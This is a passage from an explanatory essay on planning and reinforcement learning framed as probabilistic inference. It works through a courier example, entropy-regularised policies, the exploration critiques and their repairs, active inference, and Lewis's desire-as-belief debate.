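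If some rewards are positive, the modeller can subtract the highest possible reward from all of them. This multiplies every sequence's likelihood by the same number and leaves the posterior unchanged. Levine notes that the modeller can also drop the optimality variables and weight each step by exp(r/α) directly, as Ziebart did. The calculation is the same, but Levine keeps the variables because they make the derivation clearer.

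### A problem with two forks

Suppose a courier must choose a road and then a crossing. The main road has a reward of −1.5 and leads to two bridges, each with a reward of −1. The back road has a reward of −1 and leads to a bridge with a reward of −1 and a ferry with a reward of −4. With α = 1, the posterior over routes is as follows.

| Route | Return | exp(return) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
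| Main road, north bridge | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.27 |
| Main road, south bridge | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.27 |
| Back road, bridge | −2 | 0.135 | 0.44 |
| Back road, ferry | −5 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The best route is also the most probable one, but the courier is slightly more likely to start on the main road (probability 0.54) because two decent routes begin there.

Listing every route quickly becomes impractical, since thirty forks with two branches each allow more than a billion routes. Levine instead computes "backward messages", working back from the last step. The message b(s, a) is the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal if the agent takes action a in state s and acts at random afterwards, and b(s) is the average of b(s, a) over the available actions.

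After the main road, both bridges have a message of exp(−1) = 0.368, so the average is 0.368. After the back road, the bridge has 0.368 and the ferry 0.018, so the average is 0.193. At the first fork, each road's message is its own factor times the average beyond it, which is exp(−1.5) × 0.368 = 0.082 for the main road and exp(−1) × 0.193 = 0.071 for the back road. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the policy, 0.54 for the main road and 0.46 for the back road, without listing routes. At the second fork, the courier picks either bridge with probability 0.5 after the main road, and prefers the bridge to the ferry by 0.95 to 0.05 after the back road. The computation grows with the number of states and actions at each step, whereas a list of routes grows with the number of action sequences.

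The logarithms of the messages, multiplied by α, behave like the value functions of ordinary planning. If s′ is the state that follows, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),
V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),
π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α),

where the sum runs over actions and π is the policy. (Summing instead of averaging adds the same constant for each remaining choice, provided every state offers the same number of actions, and has no effect on the policy.) The first line is the usual rule that an action is worth its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the highest Q available. The second line gives a "soft" maximum, which is higher when several actions are good. After either road the best available reward is −1, but the soft value is −0.31 after the main road, which has two good crossings, and −0.95 after the back road, which has one.

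### Reward plus entropy

The courier's policy gives up some expected return because it maximises expected return plus α times entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is the expected value of −ln p, where p is an outcome's probability. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln 4, or about 1.39, when four outcomes are equally likely.

To see where entropy comes from, let q be the distribution over sequences that some policy produces, and let Z be the sum of exp(R(τ)/α) over all possible sequences. The posterior probability of τ is exp(R(τ)/α)/Z, so the KL divergence of q from the posterior is

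Σ q(τ) ln q(τ) − Σ q(τ) R(τ)/α + ln Z = ln Z − (E[R] + αH)/α,

where H is the entropy of q. No policy can change Z. Getting as close as possible to the posterior therefore means making E[R] + αH as large as possible. The table compares four policies for the courier at α = 1.

| Policy | Expected return | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the back road and the bridge | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Always the main road, either bridge at random | −2.5 | 0.69 | −1.81 |
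| Random at both forks | −3 | 1.39 | −1.61 |
| The posterior's policy | −2.33 | 1.15 | −1.18 |

The last sum equals the soft value of the starting point. A courier who cared only about return would choose the first policy, so this agent gives up 0.33 of expected return to keep some randomness in its actions.

The temperature α sets how much return the agent will give up. The probability of starting on the main road falls from 0.54 at α = 1 to 0.42 at α = 0.5 and about 0.01 at α = 0.1. As α approaches 0, the agent behaves more like an ordinary reward maximiser, and at a very high α it picks every route about equally often. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing α by ten. The unit of reward therefore affects this agent's choices, unlike those of an expected utility maximiser, because the size of a difference in reward determines how consistently the agent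 acts on it.

In realistic problems, the exact posterior is usually too hard to compute. Variational inference instead restricts the search to a manageable class of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent, and finds the best one by maximizing the same sum of reward and entropy. Levine derives counterparts of the main reinforcement learning algorithms in this way. For example, soft Q-learning replaces the hard maximum in the standard Q-learning update with a soft one. All of this assumes that actions have deterministic results. When results are random, conditioning on success also makes lucky outcomes more probable, so the method needs a correction.

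### What planners gain from it

Researchers have applied a range of existing inference algorithms to planning. Toussaint and Goerick's *Probabilistic inference for structured planning in robotics* uses loopy belief propagation, in which the parts of a large model repeatedly exchange messages, to plan reaching movements for a humanoid upper body that must avoid collisions. Todorov's version uses the fact that the backward messages involve only multiplication and addition. If we treat an action simply as a choice of the next state, the messages solve a system of linear equations, whereas ordinary planning has to take a maximum at every step. Levine notes that this advantage fades once there are too many states to list in a table.

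The inference view also gives an agent a reason to try different things. Designers often add random behaviour by hand to stop a learning agent from settling on the first thing that works. Including entropy in the objective does this automatically, and directs the randomness towards actions that look promising. Levine describes a simulated four-legged robot, from work by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues, that was rewarded for its speed regardless of direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction. The policy that maximises reward and entropy together runs in every direction equally often, which makes it a better starting point for later training on a specific route. This variety doesn't help a robot that will only ever need to run in one direction.

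The third gain is that we can infer rewards from behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues treated demonstrations as sequences in which every optimality variable was "yes", and looked for the reward function that made those sequences most probable. Suppose we watch 100 couriers who have taken the back road, and 95 choose the bridge over the ferry. Odds of 19 to 1 imply that the bridge's reward is higher by α ln 19, or about 2.9α. A model of couriers who never make mistakes would give the five ferry trips a probability of zero, so the data would refute it. The exponential model allows for mistakes, and we can use their frequency to estimate rewards. However, we have to assume that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses, and we can infer rewards only in units of α. Researchers have used the approach to infer people's intentions, for assistive robots and brain–computer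 interfaces, and to predict how people will move.

Inference also suits agents that cannot observe everything relevant to their goal. If a robot's camera cannot see behind a box, whatever is there is an unobserved variable, and conditioning treats it much as it treats future actions. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, extended the likelihood approach to such problems. In Levine's version, the designer maximises the same objective over policies that use only what the agent can observe.

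Levine also hopes, more tentatively, that this view could help with designing rewards, which he describes as often as much an art as a science. If a reward is the log probability of an event, a designer could ask how probable the event should be. With α = 1, setting a reward of −3 would mean judging that such a step counts as optimal about 5% of the time. This helps only if the designer has some idea of what the event is, which the formula doesn't specify.

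### Robots and generative policies in 2026

Recent work in robotics often starts from a policy that already works fairly well because the robot learned it from human demonstrations. Such a policy naturally serves as the prior in the inference view. The posterior probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times exp(Q/α), so training makes actions with high Q more common without discarding what the robot has learned. Developers fine-tune language models on a similar principle.

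Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability*, used this formula to train a robot arm on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and fitting a drive into a motherboard. The arm first learned from 30 to 50 demonstrations per task. In further training, the method sampled several candidate movements from the current policy, estimated the value Q of each, and weighted them by exp(Q/α). If three candidates have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and α is 0.1, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The policy then moved towards the candidates with the largest weights. The arm reached a success rate of 96.7% on the real-world tasks.

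These experiments involve two success events. The first is observable. A person watching the robot pressed a green button when it completed the task, which gave a reward of 1. Q therefore estimates the chance of a button press, discounted for delay, much as in Toussaint and Storkey's version. The second event is "optimality", whose probability comes from exponentiating the return. The button press defines success, while the exponential controls how sharply the policy shifts towards the better candidates. The method also limits how much any one candidate can change the policy, and keeps training on recorded data. Neither step follows from the posterior alone, so the inference view explains only part of the result.

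The posterior often has several peaks, so a policy needs a flexible form to represent them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FLAG*, illustrate this with a point that can move to any of four targets placed symmetrically around it. From the centre, all four are equally good. A policy shaped like a single bell curve has to settle on one target or spread itself over the directions in between. Kim and colleagues use a flow-based policy, a neural network that turns random numbers into actions through many small adjustments and can represent all four peaks. Training it is difficult. If a method draws candidate actions from the whole range and weights them by the exponential, a few candidates may take nearly all the weight, and the policy learns almost nothing from the rest. FLAG instead draws candidates close to an action the policy has already proposed. It learned the task with two candidates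 at a time, while the competing methods failed with eight or fewer. It also outperformed other entropy-based methods with flexible policies on harder control tasks.

Planning by inference does not require optimality variables. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, places the posterior on whole policies and weights each by the exponential of its expected return. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the most probable, even when rewards are random. Unpredictable behavior reflects uncertainty about which policy is preferred, so an agent that returns to a state repeats the action it chose there before, whereas the courier with an entropy bonus would choose again on each visit.

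### Active inference

Karl Friston and colleagues developed a related theory, active inference, to explain how brains perceive and act. The agent's preferences are part of its model of the world, as a prior over what it will observe, so there is no separate optimality variable. A person who likes to be warm has a model that predicts warmth, and acts to make the prediction come true. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classes active inference as a form of control as inference that needs no explicit reward function. A modeller who has a reward function can convert it into a preference prior. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, make this prior proportional to exp(reward), the same exponential as before.

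Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that the two theories differ mainly in where they put value. Active inference puts it in the prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in the likelihood of optimality. Moving value into the likelihood turns the active inference objective into the one that control as inference uses when the agent can observe the whole state.

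The placement affects how agents explore. With value in the prior, the objective includes a term for expected information gain, the average KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its beliefs before. Suppose one of two roads is closed, the courier thinks each is equally likely to be the closed one, and a reliable traffic report is available. Hearing the report has an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, and active inference counts this as a reason to hear it. Under control as inference, the report is worth hearing only if it leads to more reward or entropy later, and exploration is otherwise random. Seeking information for its own sake helps when the agent cannot foresee what it will need to know. It can also waste effort, because the report has the same information gain for a courier who needs neither road.

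Experiments give active inference qualified support. Nuijten and colleagues tested their version in three grid worlds, some of which included actions whose only benefit was to teach the agent about its surroundings. The full method did better than versions without the information-seeking terms and versions without a separate correction that stops the planner from relying on lucky outcomes. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021), an active inference agent eventually beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms at balancing a pole on a cart and at swinging up a jointed pendulum. A simple standard algorithm clearly beat it on a simulated moon landing, for reasons that were not well understood.

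The two theories also treat the agent's beliefs differently. In control as inference, the agent has an accurate model of the world, and the goal is added as an extra variable, so the agent can predict that things will go badly and still try to prevent it. In active inference, as Millidge and colleagues describe it, the model is biased towards predicting that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled. They connect this with theories of the mind in which perception and action form one continuous loop, while the separation of model and goal in control as inference matches the mainstream view in machine learning.

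## The critics' view: the optimality event is not something the agent is uncertain about

Critics object that writing rewards as probabilities is empty, because it fits any preferences. They also object that it is misleading, because the exponentiated rewards can hide the real uncertainty that an agent has about which action is best while it is still learning.

### Is the rewriting empty?

The random pointer described earlier turns any bounded utility into the probability of an event. This works for all preferences that obey the axioms, so it rules out none of them. Bordley and LiCalzi themselves say that the choice between the language of utilities and the language of targets is a matter of convenience.

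Proponents of the target interpretation reply that a target refers to a potentially observable event. For example, a firm can learn from its sales that it misjudged what battery life its customers would accept. The target language is also more than a change of notation, because it covers preferences that no fixed utility of payoffs can express, such as those of an investor whose benchmark rises in a boom.

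The optimality variable O does much worse on this test. Suppose a courier takes the back road and the bridge, for a return of −2. With α = 1, the probability that both steps were "optimal" is 0.135, but nobody can inspect the trip and find out whether they were. We can also change this number at will without changing the courier's policy. For example, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers it to 0.018. A weather forecaster can't rescale the chances of rain in this way, because weather records would show that the new forecasts were inaccurate.

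Levine acknowledges this. If some rewards are positive, the formula gives O = 0 a negative probability. The inference still works because the planner always conditions on O = 1 and never uses the probability of O = 0. The modeller can even delete O and keep only the unnormalised weights exp(r/α), and Levine calls the choice between the two models "simply a notational convenience".

We could make O observable by having an inspector approve each step at random with probability exp(r/α). A courier who wanted approval for the whole trip should then always take the back road and the bridge, which gives a 0.135 probability of approval. The policy that comes from conditioning on approval mixes several routes and lowers that probability to 0.104. Conditioning shows which routes approved couriers probably took, rather than which route is most likely to be approved.

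The charge of emptiness therefore applies mainly to the exponential recipe. In Toussaint and Storkey's version, the success event can be real, such as a person pressing a button, and repeated conditioning leads to the policy that makes it most likely. An engineer may not mind whether the event is real, since the algorithms work just as well with an imaginary one, but it is a mistake to treat the "posterior" that results from an imaginary event as a belief.

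### A posterior that is not a belief

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and observation can reduce it. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, illustrates it with a biased coin. Someone who flips the coin many times becomes more certain of its chance of landing heads, but each new flip remains as random as before. Only epistemic uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore.

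O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, accept that planning and inference are closely linked when the agent knows how its world works, but they object to extending the link to agents that have to learn this. For such an agent, "this action is the best one" is an ordinary event whose probability the agent can update as data come in. The methods that Levine surveys instead exponentiate the agent's average estimate of each reward and rescale the results into probabilities. Two actions with the same average therefore get the same probability, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other never.

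O'Donoghue and colleagues use a simple problem to show what can go wrong. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Every other action gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent knows all this, so trying action 2 once would remove all its uncertainty.

The table compares the agent's actual probability that each action is best with the probabilities from the exponential formula, for ten actions.

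| Action | Probability of being best | Formula, α = 1 | Formula, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pays 1) | 50% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2 (pays 2 or −2) | 50% | 3.9% | 0.075% |
| The other eight together | 0% | 85.4% | 88.8% |

Action 2 has an average payoff of 0, so the formula gives it a low weight. The agent knows that the other eight actions are worse than action 1, but they receive most of the probability because there are eight of them. On average, the agent takes about 25 rounds to try action 2 at α = 1 and about 1,330 at α = 0.2. A lower temperature normally moves an agent closer to the best policy, but here it makes the agent less likely to find out what that policy is.

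In a single round, avoiding action 2 would be right because its average payoff is lower than 1. With many rounds, trying it risks a one-time loss of at most 3, while a success adds 1 in every later round. The formula leaves out this value of information.

We can measure the damage by regret, which is how much less an agent earns in total than it would have earned by always choosing the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare four methods:

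- The Bayes-optimal agent, which plans for everything it might learn, tries action 2 immediately if there are more than three rounds. It loses nothing if the action pays 2 and loses 3 if it pays −2, so its average regret is 1.5.
- Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs in each round and does what is best in that world. It therefore picks each action with the agent's own probability that the action is best. Its average regret is 2, since it sometimes delays trying action 2.
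- K-learning, a modified version of the inference approach, has a regret of at most 2.2.
- Soft Q-learning, the standard inference method, has a regret that grows with the number of actions. The growth is linear at best, when the temperature is so high that the agent chooses almost at random. At ordinary temperatures it is typically exponential.

The first three results don't depend on how many slightly worse actions we add. Soft Q-learning does worse with each added action, although the agent learns nothing about action 2 from it.

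### Exploring over many steps

The problem becomes harder when the agent has to make a series of moves before it learns anything. O'Donoghue and colleagues tested this with DeepSea, a task on an N × N grid. The agent starts at the top left, and each step takes it down one row and either left or right. Moving right carries a small penalty, while moving left carries no penalty. The only reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent reaches only by moving right every time.

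An agent that moves at random on a grid of N rows succeeds about once in 2ᴺ attempts, which is more than a billion attempts for 30 rows. Soft Q-learning does little better, because until it finds the reward, it learns only that moving right is penalized. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on larger grids. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced tables of values with small neural networks, using disagreement among 20 networks to measure uncertainty. On a wider set of benchmark tasks, soft Q-learning also did significantly worse on the ones that test exploration.

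A similar example shows that an agent can go wrong even with its real probabilities if it uses them one step at a time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) describes a chain of L states with a reward of either +1 or −1 at the far end, each equally likely. At every state before the end, the agent can go on for a tiny penalty or leave without one. Going on is the best action with probability 0.5 at every state, because whether it is best depends on the final reward. But an agent that goes on with probability 0.5 at each state needs on the order of 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end.

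The agent's mistake is to go on for a few steps and then leave, which is not the best plan in either possible world. If going on once was optimal, the final reward must be +1, so the agent should continue to the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore define optimality for a state and an action together, as the event that optimal actions lead the agent to the state and that the action is the best one there. If the agent conditions on having arrived by optimal actions, the first state is the only one where it might leave, and it reaches the end in two attempts on average.

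This version of "optimality" also answers part of the first objection. It is an event that the agent really is uncertain about, and its probability changes with the evidence, so a modeller can't simply choose that probability by setting a temperature.

### Where the standard methods work well

Defenders of the standard methods can point out that many tasks don't require much exploration. O'Donoghue and colleagues agree that these methods can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty, and that they are often easy to implement and combine with neural networks. They also accept that, for some algorithms, the "probabilities" can be dummy variables in a calculation that don't represent anyone's beliefs.

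The robot arm in Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, had demonstrations to learn from, so it did not have to discover by chance that plugging in a connector was worthwhile. Weighting its movements by exp(Q/α) only had to improve a fairly good policy, and random variation around good behaviour is often enough for that. Such variation is much less useful in DeepSea, where nothing looks promising until the agent has made every move correctly.

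This defence limits the second objection without refuting it. Designers can use the standard methods safely if they know that good behaviour is easy to find, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not know this.

### Repairing the inference

K-learning changes the order of two operations. The standard method averages over the agent's uncertainty and then exponentiates. K-learning exponentiates the value of an action in each possible world and then averages. For action 2 in the ten-action problem, at α = 1, the standard weight is exp(0) = 1, while the K-learning weight is

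½ exp(2) + ½ exp(−2) = 3.76.

This is higher than the weight of action 1, exp(1) = 2.72. The probability of trying action 2 rises from 3.9% to 13%. At α = 0.2 it rises from 0.075% to 89%, so lowering the temperature now makes the agent more likely to investigate.

O'Donoghue originally derived K-learning by making the agent seek risk, but only the risk that its own estimates are wrong. In longer tasks, the agent adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action and then plans with the usual soft values. The bonus is proportional to 1/(αn), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, so it shrinks with each try. The temperature also changes on a schedule. Under certain assumptions about the agent's prior, O'Donoghue proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, which soft Q-learning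 does not guarantee.

O'Donoghue and colleagues later connected this method to the agent's real beliefs. They bounded the KL divergence of the K-learning policy from the true probabilities that each action is best. The divergence would be infinite if the policy never chose an action that had some chance of being best, so K-learning eventually tries every such action.

Tarbouriech and colleagues also propose VAPOR, a method that approximates the probability of their own optimality event, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. VAPOR maximises an optimistic estimate of the agent's reward, with an entropy term that has a separate temperature for each state and action. The temperatures depend on the agent's uncertainty, so the agent stops varying its behaviour where it has little left to learn. K-learning is nearly the same method, but uses a single temperature for all states and actions.

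VAPOR learned large DeepSea grids faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning. The researchers also added a simplified version to an existing learning agent and tested it on 57 Atari games. The modified agent matched the original agent's best performance after about half as many frames of play. It needed about two thirds as many frames as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus. The amount of computation was essentially the same. These results suggest that treating uncertainty properly can help in large problems, which O'Donoghue and colleagues had left as an open question in 2020.

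A more recent repair adds a second variable. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, introduce a yes-or-no "uncertainty" variable U and replace the estimated reward r with

(1 − P(U = 1)) r + P(U = 1) E,

where E measures the agent's epistemic uncertainty about an action and P(U = 1) is E divided by its largest possible value. Suppose that value is 1 and the estimated reward is 0.2. When E is 0.8, the agent treats the action as worth 0.68, mostly because it is unfamiliar. When E has fallen to 0.1, the action is worth 0.19. Simply adding a bonus to r would give full weight to an early estimate that may be badly wrong, while this formula largely ignores r until the agent has some evidence.

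Ma and Lee proved that, over long enough runs, their method's worst-case regret grows almost as slowly as any algorithm's can. But they had to stipulate the probability of U, just as Levine stipulated the probability of O. Nobody can observe whether U was "yes". The method succeeds because E tracks what the agent has yet to learn, and one could write the same formula without U.

### When uncertainty is not worth reducing

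Exploring more whenever uncertainty is high can also be a mistake. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) separates two causes of uncertainty about an option's value. One is volatility, where the true value drifts over time, so new observations carry new information. The other is noise, where individual rewards are a poor guide to the true value, so each observation reveals little. Both make the agent less certain, but Piray proved that higher volatility never lowers the value of exploring a single option and that more noise never raises it.

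Piray then derived an exploration rule by conditioning on optimality, replacing the exponential with the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−r)) (leaving out discounting), which lies between 0 and 1 for every reward, positive or negative. The main experiment had 200 choices among four options, and Piray ran it 1,000 times in each of three settings. The table shows the average regret, with later losses discounted.

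| Method | Volatility and noise both differ | Only noise differs | Only volatility differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential likelihood | 163.8 | 196.9 | 551.4 |
| Always choosing the highest estimate | 59.5 | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 56.7 | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Logistic likelihood | 39.2 | 74.0 | 103.3 |

The exponential rule explored too much and did worse than an agent that never explores. In the ten-action problem, by contrast, the standard method explored too little because it used only the average estimate. Here, the agent conditions its belief about each option's value on future optimality, which raises its estimate by the variance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a variance of 25 adds 500 to the estimate. The options' true values typically start only a few units apart, so the agent keeps choosing whichever option it knows least about.

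Noise also has no direct effect on the exponential rule, because averaging exp(r) over noisy payoffs multiplies it by a constant that doesn't depend on the option's true value and cancels when we rescale. Averaging a logistic curve over noise, by contrast, flattens it. An option's true value then has less influence on whether its payoffs count as optimal, so the exploration bonus shrinks, as it should.

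Some of the gap in the table is due to scale, since a higher temperature would reduce the exponential rule's very large bonus. Piray found that another common method, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate, could match the logistic rule in two of the three settings with a well-chosen multiple. No multiple was enough in the third setting, where only noise differed. This is the best evidence that the form of the likelihood matters as well as its scale. The logistic rule also matched the optimal policy, within sampling error, in the simpler cases where Piray could compute one.

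The exponential is convenient mainly because it gives equal weight to sequences with equal returns. The logistic function lacks this property, and it also needed several approximations to produce a usable rule. So Piray's result supports conditioning on success as a way to derive exploration rules, but counts against treating exp(r) as the natural choice of probability.

### What seeking information gains

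Active inference seems to avoid the critics' second objection, because its objective rewards the agent for gaining information. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, examined mathematically whether this reward is enough. They compared both active inference and control as inference with Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by replacing each estimated value with an optimistic one from the upper part of its uncertainty range. All three agents had the same beliefs about how actions change the state of the world.

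With a fixed temperature and a fixed reward function, both inference methods have regret that grows in proportion to the number of attempts. One reason is that they choose actions at random with probabilities that never fall below a certain level, so they never stop making mistakes. Making the agents always choose the highest-scoring action doesn't solve the problem, because the information bonus fades too quickly.

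After N tries of an action, the agent's bonus for the information it expects from another try is roughly proportional to 1/N, while the likely error in its estimate is proportional to 1/√N. Ignoring constants, the bonus is a tenth of the error after 100 tries and a hundredth after 10,000. If early bad luck makes the best action look poor, the bonus can become too small to bring the agent back to it. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/24, the agent takes the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs.

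The bonus shrinks at the right rate if it is the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible future values. Regret then grows with the square root of the number of steps, but the guarantee is no better than the one for Bayes-UCBVI, and usually somewhat worse. The corrected bonus covers every way the agent's model might be wrong, including errors that don't affect the reward.

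This breadth is useful when the goal keeps changing in response to what the agent has seen. Bayes-UCBVI's optimistic estimates are reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but an adversary who sees the agent's data can pick a goal for which they are too low. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Information gain doesn't depend on the goal, so the corrected active inference agent stays optimistic about all goals at once, and its regret still grows only with the square root of the number of attempts. The same holds when an agent sets its own goals from its experience. In the hardest problems with changing goals, however, the corrected agent's regret is larger than the regret for a fixed goal by a factor of about the square root of the number of states.

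## Whether desire can be a belief that something is good

The optimality event is one attempt to turn a preference into a probability. Philosophers have asked more generally whether the strength of a desire could ever be a degree of belief, or credence, which is the probability that an agent gives to a proposition.

The Humean view holds that beliefs represent how the world is, desires move us to act, and no belief rationally requires a matching desire. Some cases seem to count against this view, such as a philosopher on a hiring committee who likes one candidate but votes for an unpleasant rival because she believes that hiring the rival would be better. David Lewis defended the Humean view by replying that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though an unemotional one.

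Lewis then attacked a precise version of the opposing view in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996). According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good:

V(A) = P(G_A),

where V(A) is the desirability of a proposition A on a scale from 0 to 1, and G_A is the proposition that A would be good. Agents may disagree about how probable G_A is, but G_A is the same proposition for all of them.

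The thesis covers only rational agents, since most people sometimes fail to want what they think is good. For this reason, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) denies that the thesis conflicts with Hume. A Humean can agree that rational people keep their desires in line with certain beliefs, and can read "good" as "likely to satisfy my considered desires".

### Lewis's argument

Lewis worked within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a desirability to any proposition, including one that describes an act. Jeffrey's formula is

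V(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ | A) V(A and Bᵢ),

where the Bᵢ are possibilities of which exactly one is true. Suppose that a new job would bring friendly colleagues with probability 0.7 and unfriendly ones with probability 0.3, and that the job has a desirability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Getting the job then has a desirability of 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72. Jeffrey's usual interpretation is that V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be.

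The simpler of Lewis's two proofs, from 1996, runs as follows.

1. If the thesis is a requirement of rationality, it must hold both before and after an agent learns something.
2. Learning that A is true leaves the desirability of A unchanged. This is the invariance requirement.
3. After learning A, the agent's credence in G_A is P(G_A | A). By the thesis, this is now the desirability of A, which was P(G_A) before.
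4. So P(G_A | A) = P(G_A), which means that A and G_A are independent.
5. An agent can start with credences that make A and G_A independent and then learn something that makes them dependent. The thesis therefore cannot survive all learning.

In the table's example, a job applicant starts by treating four possibilities as equally likely. A reliable friend at the firm then gives her one of two hints. The pessimistic hint is that she will not both get the job and find that it is good. The optimistic hint is that she will not both get the job and find that it is bad.

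| Possibility | Before | After the pessimistic hint | After the optimistic hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the job, and it is good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Gets the job, and it is bad | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| No job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No job, and it would have been bad | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P(G_A) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| P(G_A given A) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

After the pessimistic hint, the thesis implies that she should want the job to degree 1/3, although she is certain that it will be bad if she gets it. If she then learns that she has the job, its desirability must drop to 0, which violates the invariance requirement. The optimistic hint creates a gap in the opposite direction. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that such gaps can be large and can go either way, so it does not help to say that desire is only roughly equal to the belief, or proportional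 to it.

Lewis's 1988 proof holds even if the agent never becomes certain of anything. When evidence merely shifts her credences, P(G_A) changes linearly, while V(A) changes as a ratio of two linear functions. Except in trivial cases, some shift makes P(G_A) and V(A) unequal.

### Does learning A leave its desirability unchanged?

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, accept that three claims are inconsistent: the desire-as-belief thesis, the invariance requirement, and the claim that A and G_A are sometimes correlated. Lewis rejects the thesis, but one could instead reject either of the other two.

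*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition that is certain to be true is no news, and by convention has a desirability of 0. As an agent becomes more confident that she will survive the day, the news that she will survive becomes less exciting, and once she is certain, it has no news value. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not yet have.

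This objection depends on where we put the zero of the desirability scale. Consider a student who cares only about passing an exam. Her chance of passing is 0.6, or 0.8 if the exam is easy, so the news that it is easy has a value of 0.2. Once she learns this, her overall chance rises to 0.8 and the news value drops to zero, but her chance of passing given an easy exam is still 0.8. If we measure desirability from a fixed worst outcome to a fixed best one, as the desire-as-belief thesis requires, learning A does not change A's desirability. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* concedes that the ranking of possible worlds can stay the same while the numbers change.

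Bradley and List try to remove the correlation instead. They split each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and assume that the world's probability is the product of the probabilities of the two parts. Learning a fact then never changes an agent's credences about values. Their construction excludes the friend's hints, because those are about both whether the applicant gets the job and whether the job is good.

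The construction shows that the thesis can be consistent, but it covers few ordinary desires. Whether a job would be good depends on facts such as its hours and pay, so the applicant's credence in G_A should change when she learns those facts. Bradley and List think the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts. Where A and G_A are correlated, they would give up invariance. In their example, a poor sprinter who is good at the high jump prefers a standard of athleticism that favours jumpers, but might prefer the opposite standard on the supposition that he will sprint well.

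### Wanting one fixed event

In the job example, P(G_A | A) is a better guide to how much the applicant should want the job than P(G_A). After the pessimistic hint it is 0, and after the optimistic hint it is 1. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a conditional thesis of this kind:

V(A) = P(G_A | A).

This formula doesn't require A and G_A to be independent, because learning A leaves P(G_A | A) as it was. It also has a simpler form. Let w be a possible world described in every detail, including what is good there. Given w, it is certain either that w is good or that it is not, so V(w) is 1 or 0. Let S be the event that the actual world is one of those with value 1. As with the step utility described earlier, the average of these ones and zeros is the probability of the event:

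V(A) = P(S | A).

The conditional thesis therefore describes an agent who wants a single success event and values everything else by how probable it makes that event. Lewis's theorem cannot refute this thesis, because the thesis is the special case of Jeffrey's theory with only two levels of value, and its formula holds whatever the agent learns.

Lewis called a thesis of this sort "Desire by Necessity" and judged it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". If S is the same for every rational agent, they must all give the same value to each fully described world. They can disagree about whether an act will lead to S, but not about whether S is worth having. Anti-Humeans wanted beliefs about the good to produce desires. Here, the agent desires S whatever she believes, and her beliefs only direct that desire, as Hume held.

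The shared S also includes some strange worlds. In his 1988 paper, Lewis imagines a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. This is excellent by that world's own standard, so the world belongs to S and has a value of 1. An agent who is sure that pain is bad will think such a world almost impossible, but she must still value it as highly as any other.

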